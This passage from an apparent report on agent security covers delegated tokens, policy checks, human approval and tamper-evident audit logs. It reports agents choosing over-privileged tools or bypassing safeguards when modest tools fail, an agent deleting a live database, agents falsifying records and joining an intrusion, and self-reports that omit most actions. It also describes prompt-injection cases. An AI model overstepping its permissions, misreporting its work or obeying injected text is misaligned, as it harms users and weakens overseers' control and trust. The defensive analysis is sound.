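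On 27 August NIST warned that companies deploying agents were going back to outdated practices, and that most of the problems had troubled identity systems for decades. In September it finalised general guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, which cover issuing, verifying and revoking them (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a post on design principles, followed in October. The demonstration project was still only planned in November, so companies have advice from NIST but no worked example to copy.

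In August Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, said that the US government also had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of AI agents (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

MCP has moved faster, and its current rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), date from 28 July. An agent must state which tool server a token is for, and the server must reject tokens that weren't issued for it. A server that calls another service must obtain a separate token and may not pass on the one it received. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that passing tokens on can put the wrong identity in the next service's logs and bypass limits that depend on who is calling. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) says the revision turns lessons from confused-deputy failures into firm requirements.

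Several weaknesses remain. Authorisation is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Tool servers that run on the user's own machine are supposed to take credentials from the environment (the settings the operating system passes to a program), and an agent with access to that machine may be able to read them. MCP's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived tokens but does not require them, and the core rules still use bearer tokens.

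Permissions also accumulate, because when a token lacks a permission, the agent's software requests a new token that combines the old permissions with the missing one. An agent that reads an order, then issues a refund, then sends an email can end up with a token for all three, though each step needed only one permission. This is meant to avoid repeated interruptions, but it conflicts with least privilege. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that none of the revision's six changes to authorisation is a new concept, and considers established practice largely sufficient for agents. That is fair when a person connects one agent to one tool, but less so when the tool has to call another service on the person's behalf. In May, tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) pointed to an open request for MCP to support token exchange for this case, in which companies were improvising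 their own solutions.

### Agents that delegate to agents

Token exchange can record a chain of delegation, with the current actor first and earlier actors nested inside it. The earlier actors are included only for information, and under the standard the receiving service must ignore them when deciding whether to allow a request.

Suppose the retailer adds an account agent that can change delivery addresses. The refund agent can't change them, but it can pass work to the account agent. The address service accepts the resulting request because the customer may change her own address and the account agent may do so for her. The refund agent's own limit no longer applies, so a stranger's text that reaches the refund agent while it is working on her ticket could redirect her parcels.

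The issuer could prevent this by applying every earlier agent's limits each time it issues a token. The standard allows that but doesn't require it, and an issuer at another company may not know the refund agent's limits. McGuinness observes that existing standards don't give companies a consistent way to represent such delegated actors, and proposes a common format in what is so far one person's draft.

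The recorded history may not be reliable either. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a note posted to the mailing list for OAuth's developers, points out that the steps in the chain are not individually signed, so a service that receives the finished token has to trust that the issuer assembled the chain correctly.

A chain of tokens can also prolong access, because a new token can outlive the one used to obtain it, and revoking the old token doesn't automatically revoke the new one. In the delegation example from Jones and colleagues, the new token expires 59 minutes after the two it came from. If three issuers in a row each grant 60 minutes and none is notified of a revocation, access can last three hours. Capping each token's expiry at that of its predecessor would reduce this to one hour.

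All of this assumes that agents delegate by exchanging tokens, but often one agent just reads what another has written. When the maintenance agent acts on a note in the ticket queue, it uses its own token, so there is no exchange and no record of delegation.

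## Deciding which actions are allowed and which need a person

A token can restrict the refund agent to one customer's order, but it doesn't determine how much the agent may pay, how often, or when a person should review the refund first. The retailer needs a policy for that, a set of rules that ordinary code applies to each tool call before it runs.

### Why fixed permissions fit agents badly

A payroll program makes the same few calls every month, so its developers can permit only those. An agent's needs change with each task, so developers usually grant it every permission that any task might need.

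Suppose 100 of the refund agent's 400 daily tickets end in a refund, and the other 300 are questions about deliveries and opening hours. If its permissions are fixed at deployment, the agent has access to the refund tool on all 400. An attacker who hides an instruction in a question about opening hours can therefore try to make the agent issue a refund, even though it doesn't need the refund tool to answer the question.

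The permissions also tend to grow. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol, tool servers request extra permissions for new features and keep them after those features are removed.

Written instructions don't reliably narrow an agent's authority. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) observes that conventional access control sets precise boundaries, whereas an agent gets its authority through language that is ambiguous and depends on context. An instruction to "sort out this complaint", for example, could cover a refund, a voucher or an apology.

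### Agents that pick the more powerful tool

Given a choice, many agents use more authority than the task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) showed this using 544 scenarios. Each scenario offers six tools, any of which can finish the job. Three have modest permissions, and the other three have broader permissions or bypass a safeguard. In one scenario, the agent must change an employee's manager. It can use the ordinary personnel process, with its checks and notifications, or write directly to the employee database and skip them.

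Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 chose badly in fewer than 10% of scenarios, while Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so in 64.9%. The choices got worse when the researchers made the modest tools fail temporarily, for reasons unrelated to permissions. GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one modest tool, and in 35 after trying two. PocketOS's coding agent behaved similarly after a credential mismatch. The tested models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

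Telling the model which tools are powerful helps somewhat. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the 544 scenarios on eight models, adding a note to each tool's description that gave its class (read, write or administer) and a privilege rating from 1 to 10. The notes reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, a cut of half. Notes about response times, in the same format, had no such effect. On most models, though, the privilege notes only delayed use of the powerful tool until the agents had tried less powerful ones. Adding an instruction to prefer the least privilege worked better, and in the best configuration the share of tasks completed without any powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. Nearly half the tasks were still either not completed or involved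 a powerful tool, so the limits have to be enforced outside the model.

### One refund through the policy check

When the refund agent asks to pay $40 for the cracked kettle, the code in front of the refund service checks five things before deciding.

1. Identity: the token must belong to the refund agent, acting for the customer who opened the ticket.
2. Action: the agent wants to make a refund, which the policy allows in principle.
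3. Arguments: the agent has supplied an order number and an amount, and both must fall within limits.
4. Data source: the order number must match the order that the customer selected on the form after signing in. A number that appears only in the text of the message doesn't count.
5. Task: the customer must have filed the ticket as a damaged or missing item. A question about opening hours never justifies a refund.
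6. Decision: the code allows the call, refuses it, or holds it for a person.

*AGENTCAP* (2026) uses a similar scheme. It lists the purposes for which an agent may use each tool, tracks where sensitive arguments came from, requires certain lookups before a change, and forbids an agent from holding two permissions that are dangerous together.

Listing permitted tools takes less work than checking the arguments of each tool call, but it misses some attacks. *ToolFence* (2026) sorted 609 attacks from AgentDojo, a public test of agents in simulated banking, messaging, travel and office work. In 524 of them, the attacker needs at least one tool that the user's task does not. The other 85 use the same tools as the task but with a different recipient, file or amount, so a list of tool names can't block them without also blocking the task.

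For the refund agent, the whole policy fits on a page:

```
The agent asks to refund AMOUNT on ORDER while working on TICKET.

REFUSE if TICKET is closed, or assigned to another agent
REFUSE if the customer did not file TICKET as "damaged" or "missing"
REFUSE if ORDER belongs to anyone but the customer who opened TICKET
REFUSE if ORDER is not the order selected on the form
REFUSE if AMOUNT is zero or less
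REFUSE if AMOUNT + earlier refunds on ORDER > price paid for ORDER

ASK A PERSON if AMOUNT > $100
ASK A PERSON if AMOUNT + this customer's refunds in 30 days > $200
ASK A PERSON if AMOUNT + all automatic refunds today > $4,000

Otherwise PAY the card that bought ORDER, and update the totals
```

The code refuses any call to a tool that has no rules. The refund tool has no field for a destination, so no message can make the model fill one in. The 30-day limit stops someone from splitting a large claim into several small ones.

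Suppose 90 of the 100 daily refunds are for $100 or less and average $30. The agent then pays about $2,700 on a normal day, and the $4,000 limit leaves room for busier days. An attacker with complete control of the agent could make it pay at most $4,000 a day without a person's approval, and only to cards that had been used for a purchase. As with the key service's limit, all copies of the agent must share one total. The code must also check and update that total in a single step. Otherwise 20 copies could each read a total of $3,950, each pay $50, and together bring it to $4,950.

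These rules belong in or directly in front of the refund service. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that designs differ widely in how they enforce such rules. Some rely on the agent to comply, some ask an AI model to judge each request, and some use ordinary code, which always gives the same answer to the same request.

### Progent and CaMeL

A person can write the refund agent's policy because the agent does one job. An assistant that books travel and pays bills needs a different policy for each task. Two designs from 2025 use a model to help write these policies.

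*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to read the user's request and write rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first rules allow only a search for that email. The list includes sending a summary of recent emails over Slack, the messaging service, so the model proposes allowing the tools needed for that. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the rules so that the agent can message only that recipient.

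One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The injection might also fool the model that writes the rules. Progent therefore passes each proposed change to a solver, a program that checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones forbade. If they would, the change needs approval; otherwise it takes effect automatically.

On AgentDojo, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% without reducing the number of tasks completed. The approver in this test accepted every expansion of the policy, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the policy changes were expansions.

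CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, separates planning from reading. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One model sees the user's request but no outside text, and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model reads the emails and web pages but has no tools, and can only return values such as a name or an address. An injection in that text can therefore change a value but can't add a step to the program. An interpreter runs the program, tags every value with its source and with who may read it, and checks those tags against a policy before each tool call.

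Separating the models isn't enough without the policy. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with the policy off, and on one model 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded. With the policy on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues note that CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it. Their extension examines the whole program before it starts, so it can enforce a rule such as "never isolate a computer without approval" before the agent has done hours of work.

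Both designs assume that the person who sets the task is honest. That assumption suits a personal assistant, but the refund agent gets its tasks from strangers. Deriving its policy from a customer's message would let that customer influence what the agent is allowed to do.

### How much each defence leaves open

An attack can fail because the defence blocks it or because the model ignores it, and published success rates combine the two. In a small banking test in *aiAuthZ* (2026), two current models resisted every attack with no defence in place. *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserts the attacker's tool call directly, as if the attacker already controlled the agent, so the result doesn't depend on the model's judgement. With that design's enforcement in place, 18 of 609 attacks still succeeded.

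In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran one such test on five defences. For each of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, they generated calls that the task didn't need and checked whether each defence would allow them. They weighted each call by harm, from 1 for reading something unnecessary to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or another person. They separately measured how many ordinary tasks the agent completed with and without each defence.

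| Defence | Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | Attacks it would permit | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 25 of 609 | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 16 of 609 | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 34 of 609 | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 46 of 609 | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 30.1% | 74 of 581 | 92.4% | 89.0% |
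| Perfect list of tool names | 35.5% | 99 of 609 | Not run | Not run |

Permission Assistant predicts whether the user would allow each call, and AC4A enforces a policy that a model writes once per task. Auto mode has a second model review each call and is the only one of the five that the study describes as already in use. Claude Sonnet 5 made the decisions or wrote the policies in every case.

The top four are too close in the first column to rank. Progent tightens its rules as a task proceeds, so it does better in use than this column shows. The differences in completed tasks are much larger. In one task, the agent had to raise a rent payment to 1,200. Progent's policy allowed that, but would also have allowed payments of 0 and 0.01, while CaMeL refused even the correct amount. Permission Assistant allowed 1,200 and refused the other two amounts.

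### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Rules that check one call at a time can miss a dangerous sequence of calls. Reading a public message, opening a private file and posting a comment may each be harmless, but an instruction injected into the message can make the agent open the file and post its contents in the comment. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report of this happening on GitHub, where an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to copy its user's private repositories to where anyone could read them.

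Willison calls the combination the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Meta's Agents Rule of Two turns it into a test for a whole session. As Podala Narasimha summarises the two ideas, serious harm typically requires an agent to combine three properties:

- it reads untrusted input
- it can use sensitive data or privileged actions
- it can communicate externally or change something

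A session should have at most two of these unless a person approves.

The refund agent has all three, since it reads strangers' messages, opens customer records, and sends emails and money. The retailer could divide the work so that no agent has them all. A reading agent would see the message but no records, and would return only a category, such as "arrived damaged". An acting agent would see the order and be able to issue refunds, but would never see the message.

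This kind of division works well against injection. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) took 649 attacks that had all worked against a single agent and tried them on a pair of agents, one that reads and one that acts. Only two (0.31%) succeeded. When the text was forced into fixed fields without splitting the agent, 14.18% succeeded, and with both measures none did. The drawback for the retailer is that the acting agent can't answer a question it never sees, so the replies become more formulaic.

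The test depends on correct labels. If somebody wrongly marks a tool as unable to communicate externally, a session can combine all three properties and still pass. Starting a new session doesn't help if the new one picks up the same data. The rule also addresses only injection. No attacker was involved when PocketOS's agent deleted the live database, so a session with just two of the three properties can still do great damage.

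### Two proposals for permissions that change

Parkinson and colleagues build the Rule of Two into elastic least privilege, in which an agent leases extra permissions from a limited budget. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The cost per minute is the total weight of the leased permissions multiplied by a factor that rises as the session approaches the forbidden combination:

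factor = 1 / (1 − share of the three properties present)

The factor is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two. With three it is infinite, so the system refuses the request whatever budget remains. In the paper's example, a coding agent has already read public problem reports, which are untrusted. Reading a public repository's code then uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write there as well adds a second property and raises the total to (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute.

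Parkinson and colleagues simulated an agent that read first and requested write access only after diagnosing the problem. It used 93 units of its budget, whereas holding both permissions for 20 minutes would have used 240. In a second simulation, an injected agent tried to collect private repositories and publish them. It collected eight before the budget ran out, and the ceiling blocked publication. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, since they chose the settings and no real agent took part. The later experiment with privilege notes supports their idea that visible costs change an agent's choices, but it didn't test the budget.

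*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes making an agent's permissions depend on current evidence that it is fit to use them. For the refund agent, that evidence might be test results for one version of the model. If the AI company replaces the model, those results no longer apply, and the limit on automatic refunds could fall from $100 to zero until the retailer repeats the tests.

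Each change to an agent's authority raises a version number, and every approval records the version in force when the system issued it. In Shajari's example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under version 41. While the order waits in a queue, the system lowers the agent's limit in response to new evidence, and the version becomes 42. The system then rejects the order and requires a new decision. Shajari tested the design with scripted scenarios in one simulated trading system. The tests show that the software follows its rules, but they don't measure the rate of blocked attacks or completed tasks.

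### Human approval is scarce

Having a person approve all 4,000 of the retailer's daily tool calls would take over 33 hours a day at 30 seconds each, and the reviewers would stop reading the calls long before they got through them.

Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove the users were careless, because most requests may have deserved approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) provides more direct evidence from a comparison of three arrangements with 113 people who had no professional software background: approving actions as they came up, leaving the decision to an automatic mode, and writing rules in advance. The written rules gave weaker protection. Most of them told the agent to ask, and most of the overreach that went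 ahead was approved by a person at the time.

Progent's perfect result with a human reviewer shows what careful review can do, but not that busy staff will stay that careful. If the retailer's reviewer sees ten requests a day and one a month is fraudulent, a reviewer who approves everything will be right more than 99% of the time. The retailer can test its own staff by occasionally adding a fake request that they should reject.

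People should therefore review only the few actions where their judgement is worth the time. Sharma and colleagues grade harm by whether an action can be undone and how far its effects spread, and the refund agent's actions can be sorted by the same two criteria.

| Action | Can the retailer undo it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order on the ticket | Nothing changes | The policy |
| Draft a reply | Yes | The policy |
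| Refund $100 or less | Rarely, but the loss is small | The policy, within the daily limit |
| Refund more than $100 | Rarely | A person |
| Export or delete customer records | No | Nobody, because the agent has no such tool |

This leaves ten refunds a day for a person, which take half an hour at three minutes each. The retailer can also make some actions easier to undo. For example, if it holds payments for an hour before releasing them, staff can cancel a bad batch. Podala Narasimha similarly recommends that agents managing servers propose changes for review and keep the means to reverse them.

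The reviewer also needs to see what the action will do. "Resolve ticket 5127" doesn't show this, but "Pay $240 to the card that bought order 88213; price paid $240; no earlier refunds on this order; two other refunds to this customer this month" does. Parkinson and colleagues advise building such explanations from trusted records, because an injected message may have shaped the agent's own account. They also advise combining related requests. In their simulation, the owner gets one question about 22 private repositories, which looks far more suspicious than 22 separate questions.

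The approved action must then be the one that runs. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) computes a keyed fingerprint of the whole request, including the recipient, the caller and the version of any document involved. A separate executor, the only component that can carry out the action, recomputes the fingerprint and refuses if anything in the request has changed since the approval. It also rejects approvals that have expired or already been used.

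### Whether tight limits make agents useless

An agent that can't act is of little use, and in some tests restrictions reduced the share of tasks that agents completed. AC4A lowered its agent's completion rate by 35 percentage points. In *aiAuthZ*, a strict list of approved payees cut completion from 100% to 80% because it blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee.

But the loss of useful work depends more on how well the rules fit the task than on how strict they are. Progent was slightly stricter than AC4A but did not reduce the number of completed tasks. The loss also depends on which model writes the rules. When Sharma and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 5 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, all four defences they tested with both models refused more of the calls that tasks needed.

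Simple defences can reduce successful attacks without making the agent much worse at its ordinary tasks. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) compares several on 76 AgentDojo tasks. When a model chose the relevant tools before the agent started, the attack success rate fell to 6.5%, and the agent completed 69.7% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 67.1% with no defence. A detector that looks for injected text lowered the attack success rate to 7.9%, but the agent completed only 42.1% of its ordinary tasks.

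Limits can help an agent finish its work under attack, because the attacker can't divert it as easily. With SecureClaw, the agent completed 60.8% of ordinary tasks, down from 70.1%, but 56.6% of tasks that contained attacks, up from 47.2%. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 31.5% to 0.6%.

The objection is strongest for general-purpose assistants, whose needs nobody can list in advance, but it is weak for the refund agent. The policy lets the agent pay 90 of every 100 refunds without delay, and the other ten customers wait for a person, as they might have done before the retailer had an agent.

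### Permitted actions used for the wrong purpose

Suppose a customer falsely reports that her kettle arrived cracked. She signs in, selects her own order and asks for the $40 she paid. The agent accepts her claim, the request meets every rule in the policy, and the refund service sends the money to the correct card.

More elaborate designs have the same gap. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as persuading an agent to prefer one seller's product over other valid choices. Ma and Schmid don't claim that every action their policy allows is what the user wanted.

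*The LLMbda Calculus* identifies a limit of tracking where data came from. In a payment task, the user has told the agent to pay whatever a document specifies. If an attacker has changed the document, the agent carries out the user's instruction and the attacker's at once. Tracking doesn't help because the user chose the document as the source of the payment details. CaMeL's developers had already excluded this case from what their design tries to prevent, and four independently built systems ran into much the same cases.

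The retailer can make lying harder by asking for a photograph of the damage or checking whether the same customer complains every month. These checks help test whether a claim is true, which permissions can't do. The refund log can't be used to spot the lie either, because a false claim for $40 leaves the same entry as an honest one.

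## Recording actions so that the record can be trusted

A good refund log can still record who paid the $40, for which customer, under which permission and with what effect. The retailer's staff will need all of these details if the agent pays the wrong person.

### What one entry must hold

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) considers a log that records only that an action happened, when, and whether the rules permitted it. Such a log would not show whether protected data left the company, whether a person had a chance to intervene, or whether the agent's delegated authority was still valid. *Auditable Agents* (2026) separately measures whether an action appears in the log and whether the entry has enough detail to reconstruct the action. An entry showing that an agent called a database, but not the query or the answer, passes only the first test.

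For the cracked kettle, the refund service could write this entry:

```
time            2 December, 14:03:22 UTC
trace           T-61c9
agent           refund agent, copy 7
on behalf of    customer C-20418, ticket 5240
permission      grant 5521: refunds on order 90356, expires 14:05
policy          refund rules, version 12: PAY
action          refund $40 on order 90356
agent had read  ticket 5240, order 90356
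result          paid, refund R-3307
order total     refunded before $0, after $40
written by      refund service
```

Designers often leave an action's arguments out of the log, such as a refund's amount and order number. The IETF, which writes the internet's technical standards, has a working draft on agent identity called AIMS that lists seven minimum fields for an audit record. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that these fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient. A log with only those fields could show that the agent issued a refund but not how much it paid.

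### Following one refund through the systems

The trace identifier, T-61c9, connects this entry to entries in other systems.

1. The customer submits the complaint form. The web server creates the identifier and stores it with the ticket.
2. The code around the model sends the ticket to the model. It logs this model call under T-61c9, with the model's version.
3. The model returns text asking for a $40 refund. The code logs a tool call, notes which model call led to it, and attaches T-61c9 to the request.
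4. The gateway checks the request against the policy and logs its decision under T-61c9.
5. The refund service pays the money and writes the entry above. The database stores T-61c9 next to the new refund.

Anyone who later finds an odd refund in the database can use the identifier to find the form that started it. Podala Narasimha recommends a single trace of this kind that also includes any human approval. Ordinary code should attach the identifier, because an injected message could make a model write a different one.

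### Attribution when one agent prompts another

If the maintenance agent breaks payroll because of a note in the ticket queue, the payroll log shows only the deployment system's account. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires every entry to include the whole delegation chain: the original requester, every intermediary and the limits that applied at each step. Where agents exchange tokens, the log can copy the chain from the token. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes designs in which each agent also signs its own step, but notes that a company can't always enforce this across different systems.

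When an agent acts on a note, there is no chain to copy, so the log has to record what the agent read instead. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes recording only the material that entered the model's context, not everything the agent could have looked up. An investigator could then trace the payroll change back through the deployment system and the maintenance agent to the note, and from there to the refund agent and the customer's ticket. This field shows only what might have influenced the agent, so if the agent had read 30 notes, the investigator would have 30 candidates.

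### Who writes the record

An agent's account of its own work is an unverified claim, and it is usually short. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with their tool-call logs, drawn from a collection of 5,851 developer sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and a model given only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. Reports were equally complete whether or not the session later needed human correction. Leaving actions out of a summary isn't dishonest, but it makes the summary a poor record.

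The code around the model can keep a fuller log, which the model doesn't write. But this code often runs on the same machine as the agent's tools, so whoever takes over the machine may be able to change the log. A gateway or refund service that the agent can't control gives much better evidence, because it records the requests it received and what it did about them. According to Greenblatt, the investigation of the July 2026 incident found that agents had falsified some records. According to an account that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion from agent logs it recovered from an outside machine, which it correlated with logs from its own platform.

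Approvals need an independent record too. In an example that Zhao constructed, a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's chat interface logged a user's confirmation of one email, and the mail gateway logged its delivery. But the authorisation server's log, which is complete for that period, contains no grant for that email. The confirmation shows only that a person or a program clicked a button under the user's account. The retailer should therefore take its record of approvals for refunds above $100 from the approval system, not from the agent.

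### A chain of four entries

Even a log in the right place needs protection from an intruder who reaches it later, and this is usually done with a hash chain. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, and it is impractical to find different data with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint is computed from the entry and the previous fingerprint.

In a simple example, each fingerprint comes from multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the refund in dollars, dividing by 97 and keeping the remainder. The chain starts from 0. Suppose an intruder changes the second refund from $90 to $20.

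| Entry | Original refund | Original fingerprint | Refund after the change | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | 40 | $40 | 40 |
| 2 | $90 | 79 | $20 | 9 |
| 3 | $60 | 31 | $60 | 26 |
| 4 | $15 | 38 | $15 | 3 |

If the intruder changes only the amount, the check fails at entry 2, where the calculation gives 9 but the log has 79. If the intruder also replaces 79 with 9, the check fails at entry 3. An intruder who can rewrite the whole log can replace all three fingerprints, and the chain will pass every internal check. Only someone who had kept the original final fingerprint, 38, elsewhere could tell that it had changed to 3.

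(With only 97 possible fingerprints, a forger could easily find an amount that fits. SHA-256, a common hash function, has 2²⁵⁶.)

The authorisation system *aiAuthZ* uses SHA-256 in this way and also numbers its entries. Its checker reports the first break and whether the cause is a missing number, a wrong link to the previous entry or a changed entry. It also provides the latest fingerprint so that the operator can store it elsewhere, for example where it can't be changed. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that if the copy stays under the same operator's control, outsiders still have to trust the operator. The retailer could send the latest fingerprint to its auditor every hour.

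### Evolving keys and trees

Between those hourly copies, an intruder could still rewrite the newest entries. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) addresses this with keys that change after each entry. The logging machine and a separate trusted machine start with the same secret key. The logging machine uses that key to compute a keyed fingerprint for the first entry, hashes it to get the next key, and then erases it. An intruder who takes over at entry 500 finds key 500 and can compute key 501, but can't reverse the hash to get key 499. The trusted machine still has the first key, so it can recompute the rest and check every entry. The intruder can still delete the most recent entries and leave a shorter log that looks valid, so the logging machine should regularly tell the trusted machine how many entries it has written.

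A chain is slow to check because proving that one entry belongs to it can require recalculating a long stretch. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) arranges the fingerprints in a tree instead. With four entries, the system combines fingerprints 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, and then combines the two results into a single fingerprint called the root. If an auditor already holds the root, the retailer can prove that entry 2 is in the log by supplying the entry, fingerprint 1 and the combined fingerprint of 3 and 4. The auditor recalculates the root from these and checks that it matches the one already held.

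The refund agent makes about 1.46 million tool calls a year. A tree of that size needs about 21 fingerprints for such a proof, and the auditor doesn't have to see any other customer's entry. The tree can also prove that today's log adds to yesterday's without changing it.

### False entries and missing entries

These methods reveal any change to entries written before a compromise, as long as the first key or an outside copy of the fingerprint is safe. They don't restore the original text, so the retailer also needs a backup. An intruder who controls the logging machine can still use the current key to add false entries, such as refunds that never happened.

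A hash chain also cannot reveal an event that nobody logged, because, as Theodoro (2026) observes in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, an entry that was never written leaves no gap in the chain. Zhao cites an experiment, *Hearsay*, that tested this with 28 injected omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software revealed none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

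Log entries can go missing without an attacker. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) gives the example of Open Policy Agent, a policy engine that holds its decision logs in memory and discards the oldest when space runs out. Configuration mistakes can lose far more entries. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting that turned off blocking on Anthropic's human feedback platforms also turned off the logging of flagged traffic. This lasted until April 2026, and afterwards the company could find that traffic only by going back to the raw transcripts.

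One remedy is to write the record before acting. The refund service would store the request, pay, and then add the result. If it couldn't store the request, it would refuse to pay. A draft called Agent Audit Trail requires this order for high-risk actions. But if the log fails, all refunds stop. The retailer could accept that for payments but let the agent keep answering questions about opening hours.

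### Anthropic's missing sessions

A review can also have gaps, even if its logs are complete. In its July review of 141,006 evaluation runs, Anthropic tried to include every run in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but the agentic search it used to find them missed a set of runs. The company found these in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

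Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. This is good evidence that it could recognise incidents of that kind, though it might still miss other kinds. Raftari concludes that an audit's coverage limits its credibility.

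An independent list could have exposed the original gap. For example, Anthropic could have compared the transcripts under review with a list of every run its systems had started, or with network records of the machines that had contacted outside addresses.

### Reconciling two logs

The retailer can check every day that each refund in the agent's log matches one in the refund service's log, and vice versa. Suppose the agent's log has 100 refunds and the service's log has 101.

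| Result of matching | Refunds | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| In both logs, with the same order and amount | 98 | Normal operation |
| Only in the agent's log | 2 | The payment failed, or the agent reported a refund that it never made |
| Only in the refund service's log | 3 | The agent's log lost an entry, the agent acted outside its logged path, or someone else used its credential |

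The totals differ by only one, but five refunds need an explanation. The payment company's statement is a third record and would also include any refund missing from both of the retailer's logs.

Without a third record, a defender can sometimes use statistics to estimate how many calls both logs missed. Suppose the agent's code logged 3,600 tool calls in a day, the gateway logged 3,800, and 3,420 calls appear in both. The code's log therefore contains 90% of the calls that the gateway recorded. If it also contains 90% of all calls, the true total is 3,600 / 0.9, or 4,000. The two logs together contain 3,980 different calls, so about 20 are in neither.

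Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals, and Theodoro tested it on agents. In the main experiment, two programs replayed recorded agent sessions while Theodoro shut down and restarted the relays that carried their logs. Theodoro had planned 300 runs but set 23 aside because of problems with their records. In 269 of the remaining 277, the true number of actions fell within the estimated range. The estimate depended on a third source, a record of what had changed by the end of the run. Without it, the range contained the true number in only 10 of the 277.

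The method also needs exact identifiers, because without them two separate $40 refunds look identical. In earlier simulations on infrastructure tasks, the range contained the true number about 95% of the time when Theodoro matched entries by exact identifier, but only 40% of the time when matching them by what the action did.

The more serious weakness is the assumption that the logs lose entries independently. When Theodoro simulated slightly heavier losses for actions that the end-of-run record couldn't show, the success rate fell to 19%, and no sign of the problem appeared in the results. An intruder who deliberately avoids both logs violates the assumption completely. The estimate is therefore useful for finding unreliable equipment, but a low estimate doesn't rule out that someone has hidden their actions.

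### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can show why they acted, which an action log can't. METR and Redwood used it to find out why agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. For the retailer, it might show that the agent paid a refund because of a particular sentence in a customer's email.

But models don't always write down everything that affects their choices, and what they write can mislead. Anthropic initially accepted Claude Mythos 5's statements that it was in a simulation, but later said it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". When its researchers showed fresh copies of the model individual tool results from the malicious-package incident, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to treat those results as evidence of a real system.

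Customers may not get the model's full reasoning. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any reasoning, and half of the reasoning passages were about 40 characters or shorter, which suggests that they were summaries. The retailer should keep whatever reasoning it receives, label it as the model's statement, and check it against the refund service's log before relying on it.

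### Privacy, secrets, retention and cost

Detailed logs attract intruders such as GTG-1002's agents, so the refund service should log a grant's number but never the token. It also doesn't need to log the customer's address or the full text of the complaint, because the ticket number is enough to find both. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends showing each role a different view of the log. Developers might see detailed steps and errors, auditors would see permissions and software versions, and a customer would see only the actions that involved her.

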